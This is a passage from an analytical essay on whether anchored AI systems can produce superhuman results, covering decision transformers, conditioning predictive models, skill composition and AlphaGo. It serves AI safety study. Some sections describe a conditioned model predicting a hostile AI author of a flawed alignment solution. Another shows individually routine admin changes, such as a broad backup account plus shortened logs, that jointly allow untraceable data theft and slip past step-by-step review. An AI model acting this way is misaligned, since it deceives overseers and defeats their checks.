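Christiano expects AI systems to become useful for generating ideas, finding problems and suggesting improvements before they become catastrophically dangerous. This is a more limited claim than that AI research assistants will solve the problem. He thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. His post originally said that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of the world. He withdrew that claim after a commenter called it a high bar, because people would still have useful work to do while AI systems were worse than them in many ways.

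The useful period could also be short. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes the argument that it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. This matters for any plan to use such systems to defend against more dangerous ones. Christiano himself expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and thinks AI's share of intellectual work could grow from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years.

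An anchor can keep one developer's system close to human behaviour throughout this period, but it doesn't constrain other developers' systems. If competitors get better results by loosening their anchors, the anchored system has to make its contribution before their systems become dangerous.

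## Can a model be asked for outcomes better than any in its training data?

A developer who wants better outcomes from an anchored system without loosening the anchor could condition the model on a score higher than any in its training data, which takes no more work than requesting an average one. If the model has learned how results depend on behaviour, it might extend that pattern beyond the best example in its data.

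### Requesting a score

The decision transformer is a simple system for testing this. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) converts each recorded attempt at a task into a sequence that lists, in order, the score still to come, the situation and the action at every step. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. If a player went on to earn 30 more points, the number 30 comes before that player's move, so the network learns what players do when they go on to earn 30 points.

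To use the network, the developer enters a target score in place of the recorded score. After each action, a program subtracts the points earned from the target. If the target is 50 and the first move earns 3 points, the network next predicts the move of a player who will score 47 more points.

Asking a model for success can make a rare success common. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A decision transformer asked for success succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random attempts, and 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000. But some of the random attempts had succeeded, so this request was within the range of the data.

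Chen and colleagues also tried targets above the best score in the data, and they report that the decision transformer could sometimes extrapolate, for example on the Atari game Seaquest. This is weak evidence that a request can produce superhuman results. The data came from an AI agent that was learning the game, and the decision transformer scored 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. On Breakout it scored 267.5, but a network that imitated the same data with no target scored 138.9, so the data already contained play well above the professional's level.

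On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, asking a decision transformer for high scores worked about as well as imitating only the top 10% of the data, with average scores of 56.1 and 56.7. The decision transformer therefore did roughly what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do. It did better when data were scarce, probably because it could also learn from the other 90%. On Breakout, for example, imitating the top 10% scored only 28.5.

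### When a request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. Write $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ for how often the recorded players take action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g$ for the target. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

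The fraction measures how much more likely the target becomes if the player takes that action. If the players could never have reached the target, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the network's choice depends entirely on how it generalizes from lower scores.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several kinds of score at once. A developer could then ask for, say, high output and few accidents. But each added requirement leaves fewer recorded attempts that meet every requirement.

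Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on three conditions. At least a fraction α of attempts must reach the target. Each action must have its usual result except with some small probability ε. And the program must reduce the target by the points earned, as Chen and colleagues' does. If the task has H steps worth at most one point each, the average score then falls short of the target by at most

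$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a ten-step task where ε is one in 10,000, the shortfall is at most about one point out of ten if 1% of attempts reach the target. If only one in a million does, the limit is about 10,000 points, which is useless for a task worth ten. With no randomness, the shortfall is zero for any target that has some chance of appearing in the data. A target with no chance of appearing has no guarantee, with or without randomness.

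The amount of data needed can be a problem even without randomness. In another of their examples, an agent first chooses between two routes. The better route can earn twice as many points per step, but the recorded players use it badly, with only a 10% chance of earning each further point. On the poorer route, the chance is 25%. Among players who earned three points, those on the poorer route outnumber the others by about 16 to one, so a model asked for three points will mostly choose the poorer route. Only attempts that score more than the poorer route allows show that the other route is better. In a 20-step task, fewer than one attempt in ten billion would score that high.

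Human data could have the same weakness. If people have barely explored a promising approach to a disease, most of their moderate successes will come from a familiar approach, and a model asked for a moderately better treatment will suggest one based on the familiar approach.

More traditional reinforcement learning methods avoid this by estimating the value of each step separately. They can join a good beginning from one recording to a good ending from another, which researchers call *trajectory stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that requesting a high score can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still calls stitching "the central limitation" of decision transformers and has a section on variants meant to overcome it. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) mentions another variant that explores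 and keeps learning from its own attempts, so it no longer relies on a fixed dataset.

### Luck that looks like skill

Most of the early tests used games and simulated robots with almost no randomness. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what can go wrong elsewhere. In their example, the recorded players choose equally often among three actions. One always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1 point, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won the second gamble. A model asked for 1 point copies these proportions and earns

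$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

on average, even though it could earn 1 point every time. More data would not help, because the model would only learn the same proportions more accurately.

Higher targets can make this worse. Suppose most savers buy bonds, but a few bet everything on a single roulette number, which pays 35 to 1. Only gamblers multiplied their money by 36 in a day, so a model asked for that result would bet everything on a single number and lose it all 36 times out of 37. Conditioning on a high score fails in a similar way when the scorer has heavy-tailed errors, but here the score is accurate and the mistake is to attribute it to the player's choice instead of luck.

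Choosing a better target doesn't always help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where the only results are winning and losing. In a version with illustrative numbers, 1% of players choose a good action that wins 99% of the time, and the rest choose a bad one that wins 1% of the time. Each action produces half of the wins, so a model asked to win chooses the bad action half the time. It wins 50% of its games, when always choosing the good action would win 99%.

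Paster and colleagues prove that asking a model for an outcome is reliable only if selecting data for that outcome doesn't change the apparent odds of chance events. If only winning coin tosses are selected, the coin always lands the right way in the data, and no policy can reproduce that. Their method, ESPER, groups attempts that differ only in luck and replaces each attempt's score with its group's average. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1 in the gambling task, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

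ESPER makes requested scores more realistic by averaging out luck, but this also lowers the highest score one can reasonably request. Record human results often depend partly on luck, so even the best strategy in the data may have an average score well below the best result. Requesting more than that average again means asking for something outside the data.

### Plans and designs outside the data

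The diffusion planners from the dispute about faces have similar difficulties. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that their plans are often unreliable when the requested result differs from those in training. The usual alternative is to generate many plans and keep the one that a learned scorer rates highest. In a simulated maze, a single plan was often poor. But with 500 or 5,000 plans, the highest-rated one tended to be unlike anything in the data and to have a value that the scorer had overestimated.

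The paper's method learns which random starting points lead to good plans, with a penalty for moving too far from the usual ones. On four groups of tasks, it generated one plan at a time and did at least as well as choosing among many. The improvement therefore came from staying closer to the data, which suggests that choosing among many had favored plans too far from it.

Requests for new designs, such as molecules or proteins, can fail for two reasons. Suppose, for example, that a model learns from thousands of variants of an enzyme, each with at most three helpful mutations. Each mutation seems to raise the temperature the enzyme tolerates by 2°C. We ask for a rise of 10°C, and the model proposes a variant with five mutations.

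The model's estimate of a mutation's effect may be wrong even if the mutation appears many times in the data. More measurements of similar variants will reduce this error, because it falls within the range of the data. The fourth and fifth mutations might also stop the protein from folding. Measuring more variants with three mutations can't rule that out, because it would happen outside the range of the data. Errors outside the range matter more as the request moves further from the data.

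The proposed enzyme may still be better than any known one, if the effects do add up. A laboratory can test this and risk only a failed experiment. The same uncertainty is much more worrying in a plan we can only test by carrying it out.

### Language models as predictors of the world

Language models learn from far more varied data than a decision transformer does. Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that this could let a very capable model predict texts that nobody has written yet. They compare training data to a camera's view of the world. To predict what the camera will show, a model has to infer a lot about that world. A prompt adds an observation, and the model predicts what else the camera would show in a world where that observation is real. For example, we could describe a research project that is just starting and ask for its report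 from a year later.

We can ask a model for a document that claims to solve a problem, but we can't directly ask for one that does, because the request has to concern something that a text can show. In an early test, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organization, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. It may only have learned that such reports make bolder claims.

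An extraordinary text is often most likely to be a joke, fiction or a false claim. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that would rarely accompany these, such as detailed reviews of the text by reliable experts. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn applies this to a fictional researcher called Alice. Listing 132 theorems she has proved makes it unlikely that she is merely overconfident, but if the best people have proved those theorems too, the list can't make her much better than them. Jermyn therefore adds that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that proof-checking software and respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The person writing the prompt doesn't need to know the solutions.

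Proponents think such requests are safer than maximizing a score. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of asking for a lot of paperclips. A maximizer might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, but a predictor would describe someone buying a lot of paperclips from a shop, because that is the most likely way for a person to get them. This is reassuring as long as an ordinary explanation exists, but for a result that people have almost no chance of producing, the most likely explanation may be much stranger.

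Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful requests could safely get a model to do whatever a group of highly capable people could do in perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This can include results that no group has yet achieved, which would count as superhuman in the strongest sense used here. They don't think such requests can safely go beyond what any conceivable human society could do. They hope that the first transformative models will fall below this limit, and that people can use them to make the next models safe.

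### Who would have written it?

The limit arises because an outcome's quality is evidence of who produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A model that has learned this will predict a computer's moves when asked for such a game, even if most of the chess in its training data is human.

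We can work this out with Bayes' rule. Suppose an AI system wrote one text in a thousand. AI texts reach the quality we ask for with probability 1 in 100, and human texts with probability 1 in a million. Then

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{quality})=\frac{0.001\times 0.01}{0.001\times 0.01+0.999\times 0.000001}\approx 91\%$$

The model should predict an AI author about 91% of the time, even though humans wrote 99.9% of its training data. Anchoring to that data doesn't prevent this, because the data includes the AI texts.

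An AI author can be harmless, as a chess program is. Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests for something like a complete solution to AI alignment, where the most likely author may be a hostile AI that wants people to trust a flawed solution. This could happen even if the training data contained no text from such an AI, because the model only has to predict that one might exist and would write this kind of text.

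A model that isn't superintelligent couldn't accurately predict what a superintelligence would write. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point against the fear that a model would take over the world by imitating a story. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a poor imitation could still do harm. For example, we shouldn't trust a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Their argument is convincing for misleading advice, which a person can write well, but less convincing for plans that require abilities the model doesn't have.

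The probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligence *already* existing also limits how unlikely a request can safely be. Suppose this probability is one in 10,000, and the model assigns a probability of one in a million to people producing the requested text. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive us could presumably produce almost any text we asked for, so the model would attribute the text to it about 99% of the time. This matches the worst case in the earlier example of a cure, where every catastrophic plan also passes the test.

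### Asking about a safer world

Jermyn's most ambitious proposal is to describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely. In his prompt, humanity bans research on machine learning in the year 2000, tightly controls computer chips and spends 2% of its income on AI alignment for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook with proofs, and other people spend a century checking it. The model then writes the textbook. Jermyn would request several versions from slightly different worlds, compare them, and check the proofs with our own software.

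One commenter objected that this world is so unlikely that a hidden AI might explain it better than human patience. The commenter argued that much of a strange future's probability may come from pasts in which an AI has already taken over, even though we assume our own world is safe. Someone asked in reply why this would be more likely than people behaving oddly. The answer depends on the model's estimates of both probabilities, which nobody has measured. Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate whole worlds at all, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds.

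A more cautious plan asks only about the near future, not alternative histories. We could ask for the posts that an alignment research forum will publish over the next five years, or suppose that researchers spend more of that time on the most important problems. We could also ask what they wish they had done differently. To give them more time, we could suppose a ban on exporting AI chip designs, which could delay powerful AI by a few years and isn't very unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues also consider more drastic delays, including a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such a scenario has to be plausible under the model, but it doesn't have to be desirable.

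These restrictions limit how much research we can get. We can't safely take five years of research, tell the model that it appeared today, and ask for the next five years. Five years' worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over five years, so the second request makes an AI author far more probable. Separate five-year requests avoid this, but they help only if the problem divides into parts that people can solve independently. Each request also adds another chance of getting a hostile author.

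Hubinger and colleagues also recommend asking for no more than the model can deliver. A developer could try requests in order of how unlikely they are, starting with the least unlikely, and stop when the answers no longer improve. More extreme requests beyond that point make the predicted author more likely to be an AI without improving the answer. This is sensible, but someone has to judge whether the answers are improving, and a text designed to mislead might look like an improvement.

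### As AI writes more of the data

Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to grow because AI systems would write more of the text that models learn from, and because their texts would get better. The table shows the first effect, with the share of AI texts that reach the requested quality held at 1%.

| Share of texts written by AI | AI author, if 1 in 100 human texts is good enough | If 1 in 10,000 is | If 1 in a million is |
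|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

The growing share of AI text matters more for moderate requests than for the most demanding one, where the author was probably an AI system anyway. If one human text in 10,000 would satisfy a request, a text that satisfies it has a 91% chance of having a human author when AI writes one text in a thousand, but only an 8% chance when AI writes a tenth of all texts. The range of requests that reliably get a human answer therefore shrinks, even if the AI systems don't improve.

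Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that its data never contain any. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough. If some AI text gets through, the model can learn that AI authors are possible. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wants. Training only on old text would avoid most AI authors, but it would exclude a lot of data and make the model less useful.

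Another possibility is to let the model predict text by AI authors, but make it more likely to predict well-behaved ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest stating in the prompt that AI developers use a method we think is safe. They see this mainly as a backup, because we would need to know of such a method. Developers could change the training data instead. Tice and colleagues' results with documents about well-behaved AI give this some support, although they didn't test requests for work beyond human ability.

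## Can familiar parts be combined into superhuman results?

A long piece of work can be unprecedented even if every step in it is ordinary. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, and at each step people choose equally often between two options, the slightly better of which adds a point to the total. People average 500 points, and nearly everyone scores between 450 and 550. A system that always takes the better option scores 1,000, even though people make each of its choices half the time. A person's chance of scoring 1,000 is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹, so nobody would reach it by chance.

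Combining familiar parts is one reply to the argument that optimization weak enough to be safe is too weak to be transformative. The idea is that a rare outcome still takes a lot of selection, but the selection can be spread over so many steps that no single step has to be strange. This works only if models can combine familiar parts in ways that people haven't, and if a whole made of safe parts is itself safe.

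Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. It can average out their individual mistakes, rely on whoever knows the subject, or combine knowledge that no single person has in full.

### Averaging out mistakes

The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues mainly tests averaging. They took about a billion games from lichess.org and trained separate models on those by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included only the written moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

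An exact imitator can't beat the best of its teachers in this way. If k players are equally represented in every position, the model learns the average of their move probabilities,

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

where x is the position and y the move. The model's expected result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best one.

The improvement comes from sampling at a low *temperature*. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, each 6% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. It finds it 82% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats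 the best player if and only if always choosing the most popular move would.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first model. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would normally take about 95% of the points in a match. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

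Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In games played by the model with the weakest teachers, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning after a move by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and that a vote removes the blunders.

Voting only helps if people make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the best move but 50% fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of diversity explains the limit at 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This supports their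 explanation but doesn't establish it, because most middlegame positions were too rare to include.

A rating of 1500 is also far from superhuman. It is slightly below the 1552 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the chess program Stockfish at level 1. They acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Joining what different experts know

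Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who works where. They copied the structure of a real one but gave everything a fictional name, so no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs stating what they believed. The researchers fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs and asked the models to complete facts.

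Averaging worked very well when errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

When non-experts share the same misconceptions, the model has to rely on the people who know the subject. It can do this without anyone labelling the experts, as long as people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if

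$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

Here r is how well each expert answers question x, and g is the share of answers to x that come from that expert. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. If each writes equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them also scores 50%. But if four out of five answers in each field come from its expert, the model scores 74%, even without low-temperature sampling.

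In the experiment, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Combining knowledge was harder. Suppose one expert knows that Ana works at a certain museum, and another knows which city the museum is in. Neither can say which city Ana works in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-part facts that a single expert knew, then asked two-part questions that no expert could answer. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording for the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact, such as the name of the museum, it answered over 60%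 correctly.

Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the link replaces a question nobody could answer with two that somebody could. This is a small example of what the reply describes, because the answer is new but each written step is familiar.

Combination is also the most plausible route to a superhuman outcome in the strongest sense, because averaging and choosing experts mostly give a model the abilities of a well-organized group. Suppose one field has shown that a disease thickens the blood, another has shown that a common oil thins it, and nobody has read both sets of papers. A model that connected them might suggest a treatment no one had thought of, from facts that had been in print for years. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of a skill that no expert has.

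### Can reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

Models trained only to imitate combined facts poorly, so an obvious next step is to reward them for correct combinations. Early results were discouraging. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. In one pairing, the model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

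Training greatly improved many of the separate skills, but it produced no gain on the polynomial test and little on most other pairings. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 percentage points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one. Problems that required giving up a familiar method for a new one were harder still, with accuracy mostly staying near zero. Training lowered accuracy by 30 points on those about the rank of a matrix, where it had started at 70%.

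Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that Sun and colleagues' model failed because nothing in its training rewarded combination. They taught an eight-billion-parameter model 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing it, and gave each a meaningless name like func_16. In a second stage, they trained the model on some of these functions, either singly or in pairs where the output of one becomes the input of the other. They then tested it on combinations of the remaining functions.

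| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Rewarding correct answers on combinations of two functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, the model usually ignored part of the combination or misread its structure. Afterwards, most of its failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

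The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had practised combination only on strings. Accuracy with four numbers reached only about 6%, and a model that hadn't first learned the arithmetic failed completely.

These gains are evidence that models can learn to combine parts, but not that they can do so while staying close to the base model, because Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

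*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a later experiment whose result it describes as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Models practised algebra problems in chains of three to five, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had already seen some chains of two during fine-tuning, but brought no improvement if it had learned only the separate problems. One possible explanation is that the two experiments used practice problems of different difficulty. A model that occasionally solves a pair gets some rewards to learn from, but it gets none if it never completes a chain of three.

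If so, developers should introduce combinations gradually, and other evidence suggests this can work. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs raised accuracy on problems joined in threes from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

#### The shape of a problem matters

How hard a combination is depends on more than the number of parts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number ones. They also learned to use arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles. The base model could already write these patterns, but it very rarely used them on the right puzzles.

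With four numbers, the models did best when the solution split into two equal halves. They did worst on patterns like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to choose division before working out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used division patterns of this shape, compared with 88% for evenly split ones.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar effect with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. They compared chains that repeat one operation, chains that switch between operations, and problems that branch and later merge. After training on separate operations, the models performed each one almost perfectly. This training helped a little with chains that repeat one operation, but accuracy on branching problems soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew.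 Training on whole problems worked much better and largely preserved the separate skills, but accuracy on branching problems still fell sharply with length.

Errors also accumulate in any long chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. He and colleagues observe that one early error can corrupt everything after it.

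All these experiments used fairly small models on problems that people or simple programs can solve, so they are weak evidence about how far larger models can go. They do show that a model can have all the parts and still need to learn to combine them, and that rewarding successful combinations can teach this. That gives the reply some support as a claim about capability.

### Do safe steps make a safe whole?

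The KL divergence of a long sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step t, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Sampling from the better half of the base model's options adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of KL divergence at each step. Over 1,000 steps this comes to 693 nats, although no single step looks odd. A KL limit of only 20.7 nats lets an optimizer make a one-in-a-billion disaster certain. In the Mixtral experiment, too, a small average per token added up to a large total.

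A system can also favour the better options more weakly. In the plan from the start of this section, this gives the following results.

| Chance of the better option at each step | Average score | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 |
| 55% | 550 | 5 |
| 60% | 600 | 20 |
| 75% | 750 | 131 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 693 |

A slight preference at each step is enough to produce a superhuman score of 600, which fewer than one person in a billion would reach. The result diverges from human behavior by 20 nats, and at about that point the guarantee against a one-in-a-billion disaster no longer holds. Choosing the best of a million complete human plans diverges less, by 12.8 nats, but would score only about 575.

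A large total divergence isn't necessarily dangerous, though. Suppose a chess model always plays the most popular move, and this move has a base probability of 40% each time. Its divergence is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, per move, which adds up to about 35 nats over a game of 38 moves. A limit that loose would permit almost anything, but this model's divergence is high only because it always plays the most popular move, while human players vary their choices.

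The actual risk depends on how harm arises. Suppose every disaster comes from a single harmful step, and the base probability of such a step is at most one in a billion in every situation the system reaches. A system that samples from the better half can at most double this probability, so the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most two in a million, despite the 693 nats.

Suppose the disaster requires 30 particular choices in a row, each of which people make half the time. People complete the sequence about once in a billion attempts. If the scorer ranks all 30 choices among the better options, the system completes the sequence every time, without making any single choice that most people would find unusual.

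An AI system that runs a company's computers might create an account for automatic backups, with permission to read every file and send copies to an outside server in case of fire. To save storage, it might also shorten how long the company keeps its activity logs. Administrators routinely make each of these changes. Together, the changes allow someone with access to the account to take every file the company has and leave no lasting record. The system could create this risk without intending to, because each change could have scored well for reliability or cost.

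Harm can also build up from repetition, as it did with the slightly low insulin doses in the diabetes simulation.

A long run of good steps may even change what the base model predicts. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a billion to an author who always finds the better option, and assumes that everyone else finds it half the time. Each better choice doubles the odds that the author is the exceptional one. After 30 such choices, the two explanations are about equally likely, and after 40 the exceptional author is about a thousand times likelier. The next step then stays close to what the base model predicts for that author, who may be an AI system, rather than for a person. So building a result from small steps can have the same problem as requesting an extraordinary text all at once.

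### Checking one step at a time

If a system writes its steps in a form people can read, someone can check each one before anything happens. Checking each step is enough to verify a mathematical proof, because a valid step never leads from true statements to a false one. A reader who checks every line can therefore trust a proof even if it is longer and cleverer than anything a person has written. Readable steps may also improve performance. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, writing down the intermediate fact nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

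Plans that act on the world have no equivalent rule. A reviewer who sees the administrator's changes one at a time could reasonably approve them all. The reviewer could also check each step against earlier ones for dangerous combinations, but a plan with 1,000 steps contains almost 500,000 pairs of steps and about 166 million sets of three. The shapes that were hard for models are probably hard for reviewers too. When branches merge, the danger may come from two steps that are far apart, and when an action is chosen before the details are worked out, the reviewer has to judge it before its purpose is clear.

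The check also misses any combining a model does without writing it down. Abreu and colleagues' model answered some two-part questions correctly without stating the link, though not many more than it would have by guessing.

Training can also make the steps less familiar. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught a model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to combine several rules into a single step and to carry out independent simplifications at once. They found the same kind of compression when a language model simplified logic circuits, with solutions that it had rarely produced before training. The compressed steps were valid, but a reviewer would have more to work out at each one. They also weaken the claim that every part is ordinary, since a step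 that the base model rarely takes isn't familiar.

A reviewer could also look for signs of optimization across the whole plan. In the example with 1,000 choices, a person takes the better option 500 times, give or take 16. A system that takes it all 1,000 times is easy to spot, even though each choice is only weak evidence. But the reviewer has to know which options the scorer prefers, and the test detects optimization rather than harm, so it would also flag a brilliant plan for a cure.

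A more direct remedy is to reject any step that would break a stated condition. For the company's computers, the condition could be that no account may both read every file and send data outside. If the system starts in a state that meets the condition and every step preserves it, the condition will hold after any number of steps, however the system combines them. This makes safety work more like a proof, but it protects only against the dangers that someone thought to write down.

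## Is an anchor needed where success can be checked exactly?

In some tasks, written rules fully define success. In Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, the rules determine who has won any finished game. A scorer that applies them makes no mistakes, so an optimizer has none to exploit. Such tasks let us see what human data adds when it isn't needed to protect against scoring errors.

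### Go with and without human games

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict expert moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They then trained a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

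To choose a move, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. It favoured moves with a high estimated value plus a bonus

$$u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N$ is how often the search has already tried that move. The bonus steers the search toward moves that people would consider, but it shrinks as the search learns more. An unusual move can therefore still win if the search tries it and finds it strong.

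Silver and colleagues found that the network trained to imitate human games guided the search better than the stronger copy trained further by reinforcement learning. They suggest that people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The human games were useful here as a source of moves for the search to consider.

In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. A policy that always plays such a move has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, from human play on that move alone. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranked individual moves could play the move at most 1% of the time, so a tight anchor would probably have ruled it out.

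But Google gave the same estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won. A move can be very rare in human play and still be within human ability, so an anchor that suppresses rare moves will also suppress some of the best human ideas.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human games. It started with the rules and played at random at first. A single network estimated both the best moves and the likely winner. For each move in a training game, the program searched 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's own. Training then moved the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices and its predictions of the winner toward the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

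| Program | Human data | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Started from human games | Beat the European champion 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Started from human games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Started from human games | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. This result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different networks. In a separate comparison, each of AlphaGo Zero's two changes to the network added about 600 rating points. A player with a 1,200-point advantage should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the better network alone could explain the score.

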